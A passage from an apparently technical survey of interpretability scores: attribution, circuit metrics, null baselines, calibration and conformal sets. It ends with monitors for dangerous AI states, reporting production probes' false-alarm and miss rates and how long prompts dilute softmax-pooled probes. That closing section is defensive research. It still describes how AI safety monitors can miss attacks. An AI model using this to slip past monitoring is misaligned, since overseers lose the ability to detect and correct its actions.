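The same choice arises whenever someone attributes a classifier's output to parts of its input. Many methods use the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each input number changes. The log-probability of class c is its logit minus L, the log-sum-exp of all the logits. The gradient of L is

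∇L = (e^(z_1)∇z_1 + … + e^(z_K)∇z_K) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)) = p_1∇z_1 + … + p_K∇z_K

so

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − (p_1∇z_1 + … + p_K∇z_K)

The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the chosen logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive an equivalent formula. They point out that a feature that raises every logit equally gets an attribution of zero.

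For the court ruling, with shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, suppose three words affect the logits at these rates:

| Word | Law | Medicine | Sport | Attribution of law's logit | Attribution of law's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "verdict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| "professional" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "doctor" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.19 |

The logit attribution gives "professional" the most credit, although the word fits all three subjects equally well. The log-probability attribution gives it none. "Doctor" raises law's logit but lowers law's probability, because it raises medicine's logit more. Attributing the probability itself multiplies the last column by 0.84, so the pattern stays the same.

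*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows the effect in a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. With "tiger cat" as the target, a heatmap based on the logit also highlights the dog, while one based on the probability doesn't. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) separated a zebra from an elephant in a similar way, but warns that its maps aren't necessarily meaningful for every class, even though they always distinguish the classes.

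Probability attributions also fade when the network is nearly certain. The formula above can be rewritten as

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) × (∇z_c − weighted average of the rivals' gradients)

As p_c approaches 1, the first factor approaches zero. In another example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, a network was so sure it saw an axolotl that the probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal, while the logit heatmap worked. The paper's remedy is to attribute the sum of the logit and the log-probability. Another is to drop the factor 1 − p_c and use only the second bracket, which is the "weighted contrast" that Wang and Wang proposed in *Why Not Other Classes?*

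Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed that each attribution describes the quantity it is meant to explain. Changing an image's pixels as the logit attribution indicated raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. In another test, they blurred bird photographs except for the regions that supported the second most likely species. That species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit heatmaps and to 0.76 with contrastive ones. This measure favours the contrastive method, since evidence common to both species can't affect it.

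Attributing the logit doesn't necessarily provide absolute evidence either. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas modified an image classifier by adding to every logit ten times the total activation in the top left corner of its last pooling layer. Because every logit changed by the same amount, the classifier's probabilities stayed the same. The logit heatmap for a soccer ball moved to that corner, while the probability heatmap still showed the ball. They made this change deliberately, but softmax training wouldn't correct a similar quirk that arose by accident.

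### Huskies and malamutes

*CAPE*, by Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, presents a heatmap method of the same name that builds the comparison into the classifier. The method applies a softmax over the classes at each region of the image and multiplies the result by a weight for that region. For each class, these regional contributions add up to the predicted probability. In a photograph of a Siberian husky, CAPE can show which regions account for the 1.9-percentage-point lead of "husky" over "Alaskan malamute".

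On ImageNet, the heatmaps for the two most likely classes overlapped by 84.4% with a standard method based on logits, but by only 11.0% with CAPE. CAPE tends to leave out features that huskies and malamutes share, such as the torso. The classifier still depends on those features, and its confidence fell by an average of 17.5% when its input contained only the regions CAPE highlighted. A variant called μ-CAPE, which restores the shared regions, reduced the fall to 12.7%, but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

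Chowdhury and colleagues call CAPE's contributions "absolute" because they add up in this way. They are still relative in the sense used here, because the probabilities are shares among the listed classes.

### Logit differences in circuits

Circuit analysis looks for the components of a network that carry out a particular task. A common experiment is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", where researchers measure the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".

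The usual measure is the logit difference. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that researchers generally recommend it because it controls for components that promote both answers. If a component adds 3 to the logit of every name, the difference stays the same.

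That component may still be essential, because it helps the model produce a name at all. A logit difference leaves it out by design, so the resulting circuit explains only the choice between the two names. The difference also can't show whether a component raised "Mary" by 3 or lowered "John" by 3.

A logit difference can keep growing near certainty, where a probability has little room to rise. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit.

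### Shifts that a comparison removes

Comparisons are also unaffected by changes that shift every candidate's score by the same amount. If a new prompt format lowers every logit by 5, the court ruling's logit for law falls from 2 to −3. A user who accepts "law" only when its logit is above 0 would now reject it, although its lead over medicine hasn't changed.

The level of the scores can also differ between layers and models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses normalized scores partly because models have different absolute logit scales. Normalizing also helps separate a change in the scores of the answer letters from a change across the whole vocabulary. The paper uses raw logits too, because they can show when a component pushes an answer below average. After the softmax, low and average logits can both become probabilities near zero.

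Normalization removes an added constant but not a difference in scale, so comparing shares between two models can still mislead. The constant it removes may also be the information the user needs. A prompt format that lowers every logit by ten has the same effect on the scores as replacing the court ruling with the soup recipe, so the user can't tell from a single set of logits which happened.

### When a comparison is enough

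A comparison is the right question when the candidate set is known to be complete, as when a truth probe is used only on statements that the model takes to be true or false. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used such a set for subtraction, with the whole numbers from 0 to 99 as candidates. This works for Llama 3.1, which represents each of these numbers as one token. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits, so a correct answer of 47 starts with the token "4", and a forced choice among the candidates could record it as 4. Zhang and colleagues left those models out of the subtraction test.

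A comparison is appropriate when two conditions are measured on the same instrument, because an unknown zero point then cancels. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the standard version, which subtracts the logit difference on an altered prompt from the logit difference on the original prompt. Suppose the true values are 3 on the original and −3 on the altered prompt, but the model has a constant bias of 1 towards "Mary". The measured values are then 4 and −2, and the gap is still 6.

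This condition fails when the experiment changes how the rest of the model behaves. If researchers disable a component that copies the right name, backup components can partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 10 to the logit difference would seem to add only 3.

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the components outside it. Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known circuit for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, it kept 96% of the model's average logit difference, measured against an empty circuit. When they used activations from other prompts instead, it kept only 64%. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) likewise found that changing the replacement could change which of several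 circuits of the same size ranked highest, and that a higher-scoring circuit sometimes performed worse on new prompts.

A comparison is the right question to ask when its result only suggests a hypothesis for a causal test. A misleading comparison then leads to nothing worse than a failed experiment. For example, Tan and colleagues masked the input tokens that their attributions ranked highest. On average, masking about two tokens was enough to stop the model from making its error.

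The test is much less useful if it misses the same failures as the comparison. The circuit that kept 96% of the average logit difference reproduced only 15% of GPT-2's errors (prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name). Such a failure can easily go unnoticed in an average. In one set of 26,000 prompts, the model made only 225 errors. If a circuit changed the logit difference from −0.5 to 0.5 on all 225, the average would rise by less than 0.01.

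The problem here comes more from the averaging than from the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues also compared only two names, but they exposed the problem by checking the circuit's choice against the model's on each prompt. Other methods had found circuits by matching the model's whole output distribution, and those circuits reproduced only 11–42% of the model's errors in the same test. Restoring some components that the original circuit had left out raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

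## How can an explanation score be given a meaningful zero and a calibrated scale?

A logit of −8 for law is hard to interpret without knowing how texts unrelated to law usually score. Suppose 1,000 such texts get law logits that average −7, with a standard deviation of 2. These scores form a null distribution, the scores a method gives when the thing sought is known to be absent. Subtracting the average from a logit and dividing by the standard deviation puts zero at the typical score for a text unrelated to law. The soup recipe's −8 becomes −0.5, which is unremarkable, and the court ruling's 2 becomes 4.5.

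A null distribution can also show that a relative score is weak evidence. If 30% of the texts that are not about law get a softmax share of at least 0.84 for law, a share of 0.84 is poor evidence that a text is about law.

The method assumes that the texts in the null resemble the ones that will be scored later. If the null texts were all recipes, the rules of a chess club might look like law, because their formal language scores higher than recipes do.

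*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model's activations, includes a null of this kind. Each real dataset contains words that belong to one concept, while the control contains unrelated nouns. A method that finds real structure should do worse on the control. In Gemma 3 27B, and for some methods in Qwen 3.5 4B, some real concepts scored below the unrelated nouns.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

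In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for matches that arise by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a probe trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss.

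The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Even if no copy does as well, p can't fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100.

Testing against 100 randomized copies of BERT changed the conclusions considerably. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained network easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the copies. A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. This time the researchers randomized the layers but kept the learned word vectors.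 Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

A probe can succeed on a random network because each word still gets its own vector, and enough of that vector survives for the probe to pick up words like "awful". Whether this is a false positive depends on the claim. Random guessing is the right comparison for the claim that the activation carries information about sentiment, and the untrained network does carry some. The claim that the network learned to work out sentiment requires the probe to do better on the trained network than on untrained copies.

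The paper calls this test a low bar because several incompatible explanations can pass it. In its example, two components A and B each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the output. They are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Forcing one component at a time to 1 while the input is 0 separates the explanations, because the output becomes 1 each time and only the circuit with both components predicts both results. The paper argues that researchers should report all the explanations that fit equally well unless they have an experiment that separates them.

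### Directions that mean nothing

Using random directions as a null takes less compute than using random networks. The simplest such null draws directions uniformly from activation space, but it is very easy to exceed. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.08 is five times the typical value. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) says that exceeding this kind of null is weak evidence by itself.

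In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's direction from the activations reduced the separation between the concept's two sets of examples by 66.3% on average, about 2,550 times the median effect of removing a random direction. The paper acknowledges that this random baseline measures the number of dimensions, not anything about concepts.

A stricter null draws random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that this null can become impossible to beat in Llama and Qwen models. A few entries in their activations are very large, so nearly all the random directions point along those entries, and so do many concept vectors. In one Qwen model, the vectors for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine of 0.90 for this reason. The paper's main fix is to divide each entry by its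 own standard deviation before computing the concept vectors and the null.

Shuffling the labels gives another null. The researcher randomly assigns "law" and "not law" to the training texts, then builds a concept vector in the usual way. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), directions matched to the activations show whether any typical direction would produce the effect, while shuffled labels show whether the fitting procedure would produce it without real labels. For vectors built from pairs of examples, *SteerCheck* (2026) tests a variant that randomly reverses the difference within each pair before averaging. It warns that the resulting directions can still be partly aligned with the real one.

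A p-value alone may not show how far a score is from its null. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports a measure for Llama 3.1 8B that was 0.601 when directions were taken from mathematics questions to film questions, and 0.138 when they were taken from film to mathematics. Both scores had a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 random draws. But the first was far outside its null range of −0.075 to 0.075, while the second was only moderately outside its range of −0.080 to 0.052.

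### Random parts that pass the usual tests

Some common measures of success give high scores to meaningless concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in a bottleneck with random directions and found that the final classifier could still be competitively accurate.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and the "concepts" are the random mixtures 0.3a + 0.8b and −0.5a + 0.1b. These are two equations in two unknowns, so the classifier can recover a and b exactly, whatever the concepts are called. Real activations have thousands of entries, but if they vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are generally enough to recover them. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck's "yellow belly" score is related to yellow bellies.

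Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed some parts of the autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest as usual.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
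| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps are a serious problem for the measures, but they don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. One of the baselines lets each feature move until its cosine with its random starting direction falls to 0.8. A feature at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept that was perpendicular to its starting point, so this baseline can learn quite a lot.

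Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### Ten thousand chances to be wrong

A 5% false positive rate is tolerable for one concept but not for thousands. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) gives an example where an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if the test finds all 100, it also flags about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of its 595 discoveries are false.

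The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each concept then needs a p-value below 0.000005. By the formula above, that would take about 200,000 random draws, so a null built from far fewer draws can't support a search over a large list.

A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the discoveries. The standard procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For 100 of 10,000 concepts to pass at a false discovery rate of 10%, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most 0.001, which requires only 999 draws. Concept scores are often correlated, which can invalidate some corrections. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses a version that remains valid under any dependence between the tests.

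*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives each autoencoder feature its own control, a "knockoff" variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then learns from the features and knockoffs together, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. Useless features should be as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of false discoveries among the strongly positive ones.

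Enkhbayar tested which of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia 70M help predict whether a film review is positive. The method selected 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. A feature can miss the cut through lack of data or because a similar feature received the weight instead, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee on the false discovery rate requires a correct model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a bell curve, which is a doubtful fit for features that are often exactly zero.

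### Making 80% mean 80%

A null distribution shows whether a score is unusual, but not how likely the concept is. Calibration is meant to supply that probability. A calibrated scorer is right in about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that passing a probe's raw score through a sigmoid isn't enough, since this forces the score between 0 and 1 without checking it against outcomes.

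Three methods are common, and all of them need labelled examples that the scorer didn't train on.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number, T. A T above 1 lowers overconfident shares, and a T below 1 raises underconfident ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the method never changes the order of the candidates, so it doesn't change accuracy. The method assumes that one T suits every input.

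Platt scaling adds a shift:

calibrated score = sigmoid(a × logit + b)

Suppose the labelled texts give a = 0.5 and b = −2 for law. A logit of 4 then means a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 means a probability of 0.27. Without the correction, the sigmoid would give a probability of 0.5 at a logit of 0. The shift gives the scale a meaningful midpoint if the true relationship roughly follows this S-shape.

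Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the examples by score and fits a step function that never decreases. If texts with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are labelled "not law", "law", "not law" and "law", the middle two are out of order, so the method averages them and returns probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The 0 and the 1 are each based on a single text, which illustrates why *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes the method as more prone to overfitting.

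Calibration also depends on correct labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish random labelling errors, which can cancel out, from systematic ones. For example, if a vision-language model labels every picture of the sky as also containing clouds, a "clouds" score calibrated on those labels will estimate how likely the model is to apply the label, rather than how likely the picture is to contain clouds.

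### Why calibration can't find the soup recipe

Temperature scaling can't recover the overall level of the logits, so it can't separate the court ruling from the soup recipe. A more flexible method could use the raw logits, but if every calibration text concerned law, medicine or sport, it would estimate only how often "law" is correct at a given score when one of the three is correct. To get the probability for all texts, the user has to multiply this estimate by the probability that the list contains the answer, as with a Bayesian posterior over a closed list.

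Suppose that "law" is right for 84% of the in-set texts with a calibrated score of 84%. Among all texts with that score, "law" is right for only 63% if a quarter are out of set, and for none if all are. The calibration data are the same in every case because they contain no out-of-set texts, so they can't be used to estimate how often the list contains the answer.

Calibrating each concept separately as a yes-or-no question avoids this if the negative examples include texts to which none of the concepts applies. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) used isotonic regression to calibrate separate scores for concepts such as the colour of a bird's belly. They then passed the scores to a tree of rules that predicts the species. Calibration raised the tree's accuracy from 77.7% to 86.3% with 20 species, and from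 59.4% to 65.2% with 200. On a set of 50 kinds of animal, accuracy was already 95% and didn't improve.

Calibrated concept scores alone can sometimes signal a problem with an input. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that a model's concept scores became much more uncertain when they added noise to photographs of birds. Their own model uses Platt-scaled uncertainty to determine how far an input can be trusted. But a clear photograph of an unlisted species shows the bird's attributes, which noise would hide, so every concept score could be confident and correct while the species label is wrong.

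### Three ways to offer "none"

Since calibration can't find out-of-set inputs unless it has examples of them, a scorer needs some other way to answer "none of these":

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A "none" class trained on chosen examples | The examples represent what will turn up | A new kind of input resembles a listed concept more than it resembles the examples |
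| Separate yes-or-no scores | Each concept's negative examples are varied enough | One false positive anywhere on a long list prevents the answer "none" |
| Rejection by distance | Out-of-set inputs lie far from the examples of the listed concepts | The input is similar to a listed concept, or a listed concept appears in an unusual form |

Training on chosen examples gave the best results in the earlier experiments on apple leaves and invented cities, but the test inputs in both were either very different from the listed classes or much like the training examples of "none".

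When concepts are scored separately, a longer list makes at least one false positive more likely. Suppose each of 100 concepts has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent. An input to which none of them applies then has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. The thresholds therefore have to become stricter as the list grows, which makes the scorer miss more real cases.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's tree of rules combines an absolute score with a distance. Each rule can apply partly, and whatever it leaves unsupported counts as "ignorance" instead of going to a class. If a single rule that gives 90% to sparrow and 10% to finch applies with strength 0.95, sparrow gets 0.855, finch gets 0.095 and ignorance gets 0.05. At strength 0.3, they get 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70. The tree keeps every class whose score trails the top score by no more than the ignorance value, so it returns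 "sparrow" in the first case and abstains in the second.

The tree weakens a rule when an attribute is outside the range in the rule's training data, so that ignorance rises for strange inputs. In tests with inputs far outside that range, this raised the AUROC of the ignorance score from 0.23 to 0.99 and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. Weakening rules this way doesn't help with a new species whose attributes are all within the normal range, because the rules still apply at full strength. For those cases, the tree also checks the attributes that the rule didn't use. A bird might satisfy a rule about its belly and crown but have a bill unlike that of any training bird that satisfied the rule. The tree then gives the bird a high distance and can show that the bill is the reason.

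The researchers tested this on species they had removed before training the concept detector and the tree. The other two detectors in the table used the same calibrated concept scores.

| Method | Unseen birds: AUROC | Unseen birds: rejected | Other unseen animals: AUROC | Other unseen animals: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of rules | 0.682 | 10.2% | 0.862 | 57.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.702 | 13.5% | 0.880 | 56.2% |
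| Nearest neighbours | 0.705 | 13.6% | 0.882 | 53.2% |

The tree had a moderate AUROC of 0.682, but at the chosen threshold it gave a known species' name to about nine in ten birds of species it had never seen. The distance detectors did only slightly better. Unseen species mostly have familiar attributes in new combinations, and the listed attributes may not be the ones that distinguish them. The more varied animals were much easier to reject.

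In the paper's tests on tabular data, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known cases, the tree's distance score rejected 36.5% of cases from a new class. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a softmax spreads its shares, rejected 4.0%, fewer than rejecting 5% of cases at random would have caught.

### Full, single and empty sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one label, and promises that the set will contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To set it up, a researcher takes labelled examples and records the score that each one's correct label received. Suppose nine texts give these sigmoid scores for their correct labels:

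0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60

For 90% coverage with nine examples, the threshold is the lowest of these scores, 0.60. The set for a new text contains every label that scores at least 0.60:

| New text | Law | Medicine | Sport | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | Law |
| Column about a footballer's injury claim | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Law, medicine, sport |
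| Soup recipe | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | Empty |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret a set with one label as a confident answer, a set with several labels as an uncertain one, and an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify.

Softmax shares can't produce all three kinds of set at one threshold. With three labels, the shares sum to one, so the smallest is at most one third and the largest is at least one third. A full set therefore requires a threshold of at most one third, and an empty set requires a threshold above one third. The recipe and the ruling get the same set at any threshold because their shares are identical.

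The 90% guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new text comes from the same source as the nine examples, the ten scores for the correct labels are equally likely to be in any order. The new text therefore has a one in ten chance of having the lowest score, which is the only way its correct label can miss the threshold. The guarantee is an average over all texts, so coverage can be much worse for a rare concept. An empty set doesn't prove that an input is out of set, because some of the permitted 10% of misses can be empty sets for ordinary texts.

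When the data shift, the ten scores are no longer equally likely to be in any order, so the guarantee fails. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured this by adding random noise to seven datasets. When the noise was as large as each feature's normal variation, the coverage of standard conformal sets fell from about 90% to 55%. The sets still contained only 1.09 labels on average, so their size gave almost no sign of the lost coverage. Sets based on the tree's own evidence scores grew from 1.35 to 4.10 labels and kept 77% coverage, still well short of 90%.

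Coverage can also fail without a shift if some correct labels never appeared in the examples. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that coverage can't exceed one minus the probability that the next case has a new label. In their example, that probability is one half, so a method designed for 90% coverage achieves at most 50%.

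Xie and colleagues address this by adding a "joker" to the set, which stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they build on a method by Good and Turing from the study of rare species. If many labels have appeared exactly once, others probably have not appeared yet. Suppose someone labels 200 texts without a fixed list, and 30 topics appear only once. The next text then has an estimated 30/200, or 15%, chance of having a new topic. Xie and colleagues use a slightly larger figure, (30 + 1)/(200 + 1), and include the joker unless this is small enough. They can also use the content of the new text to improve the test.

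This partly solves the earlier problem of choosing a prior for "something else", because the figure comes from data. But someone has to recognize and label each new topic when it appears. That is feasible for texts, but there may be nobody who can tell when two of a network's activations share an unnamed internal state.

### What to report with a score

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers state their nulls, their uncertainty and the scope of each claim. For a concept score, a short record could cover most of this:

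| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | Law, medicine and sport, each scored separately |
| Raw score | Law logit of 2 |
| Null | 1,000 letters and articles not about law, with an average of −7 and a standard deviation of 2 |
| Threshold | −2.3, set in advance, which 1% of the null texts exceed |

The raw score and the null let a reader see how far the result is from the threshold and apply a stricter one if necessary. If the researcher searched many concepts, layers or positions before finding the score, the record should also give the number searched, because the 1% applies to a single test. A calibrated probability is also useful if the record describes the texts used to calibrate it.

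Researchers should report the candidate set even when the scores don't depend on one another. *Dead Salmons* argues that when researchers restrict the possible explanations to a short list, readers should treat the restriction as an assumption, not a finding. In the soup recipe example, readers who see the list can tell that cooking was not among the candidates tested.

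## What can a monitor for dangerous internal states infer from such scores?

A monitor reads a model's activations or outputs while the model is running and flags signs of something dangerous. Almost everything it reads is harmless, so the right answer is usually "none of these". A softmax over "deception", "sabotage" and "flattery" can't give that answer and would pick one of the three even for an ordinary conversation about cooking.

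### Monitors in use

Most monitors that AI companies have described are yes-or-no classifiers, which can output "no". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes in detail probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini.

The positive training examples include attack requests that security experts collected. The negatives include ordinary chats, coding requests, and "hard negatives", which are harmless questions that look like attacks, such as asking how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. "Not an attack" therefore covers a wide range of text, whereas the "false" side of a two-sided truth probe covers only false statements.

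The researchers set the threshold by minimizing a weighted average of three error rates: false alarms on ordinary traffic (weight 50), missed attacks (weight 5), and false alarms on hard negatives (weight 2). One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the uncertain cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

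*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological and other weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe's threshold can be lenient because a flag leads only to a second check. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. The 0.05% includes correct and mistaken refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate.

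OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). For Astra, its next model, it also runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and can stop a task automatically. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then have to review the action. OpenAI warns that these systems may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic likewise expects Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers to block some harmless requests, because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber abilities, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

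The Gemini paper measures false alarms and missed attacks for several detectors:

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, security questions | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
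| Probe with softmax over tokens | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe with maximum over tokens | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Probe with plain average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The chosen probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. A security company would therefore get far more false alarms than the average customer, even if the probe worked as intended.

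### Softmax over tokens

A probe usually scores each token, so a monitor needs a rule for combining thousands of scores into one. One common rule is a weighted average whose weights come from a softmax over positions. These weights sum to one, so a larger weight for one token leaves less for the others, as with the shares of the concepts law, medicine and sport.

This normalization doesn't remove the overall level, because the weights multiply the raw scores. Three passages with logits of −8, −10 and −11 get weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, but their weighted average is −8.35, which is still a clear "no". The trouble comes when one passage scores much higher than the rest. Suppose a biology lecture has 100 passages, and 99 of them have a logit of −4, while one that names a toxin has a logit of 3:

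| Rule | Combined logit | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.93 | 0.02 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 2.42 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Average of the top eight | −3.13 | 0.04 |

The softmax gives the passage about the toxin 92% of the weight, so the evidence from the other 99 hardly counts.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found this kind of false alarm in probes that read harmless biology text. They blame the probes' emphasis on a few high-scoring tokens, since the problem persisted even when the training data included many harmless texts from the same field. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and, when training on harmless texts, penalize scores that vary a lot among suspicious windows. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new probe detected 35.55% more harmful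 exchanges than strong existing probes, a relative improvement that would raise a detection rate of 60% to 81%.

However, the windows overlap. One token can lie in up to 16 of them, so the top eight can all contain the same token. The rule therefore requires less agreement than the lecture example suggests. The advantage also shrank on general high-stakes conversations, where another probe sometimes did slightly better.

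Cunningham and colleagues' probe uses a softmax in its training loss but not in its final score. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each exchange while the model is still writing. Two exchanges can have the same harmless opening and different labels, and an ordinary loss would push the probe's output towards 50% throughout that opening. The softmax gives little weight to positions where the probe's score is low, so the probe can learn to give low scores until harmful content appears. With this weighting, a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also produces a large training loss.

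In very long prompts, a softmax can have the opposite effect and make a probe miss an attack. The weights must sum to one, so each token's weight shrinks as the prompt grows. A token whose weighting score is 5 above all the others gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 0.015% among a million. The long test prompts for Gemini averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The Gemini paper states that the softmax causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but in its results the softmax probe flagged 0.0% of the harmless ones and missed 87.9% of the attacks.

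Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but, like the SuperActivator detector, needs a stricter threshold for longer texts. As a compromise, the chosen probe computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

### Thresholds that stop working

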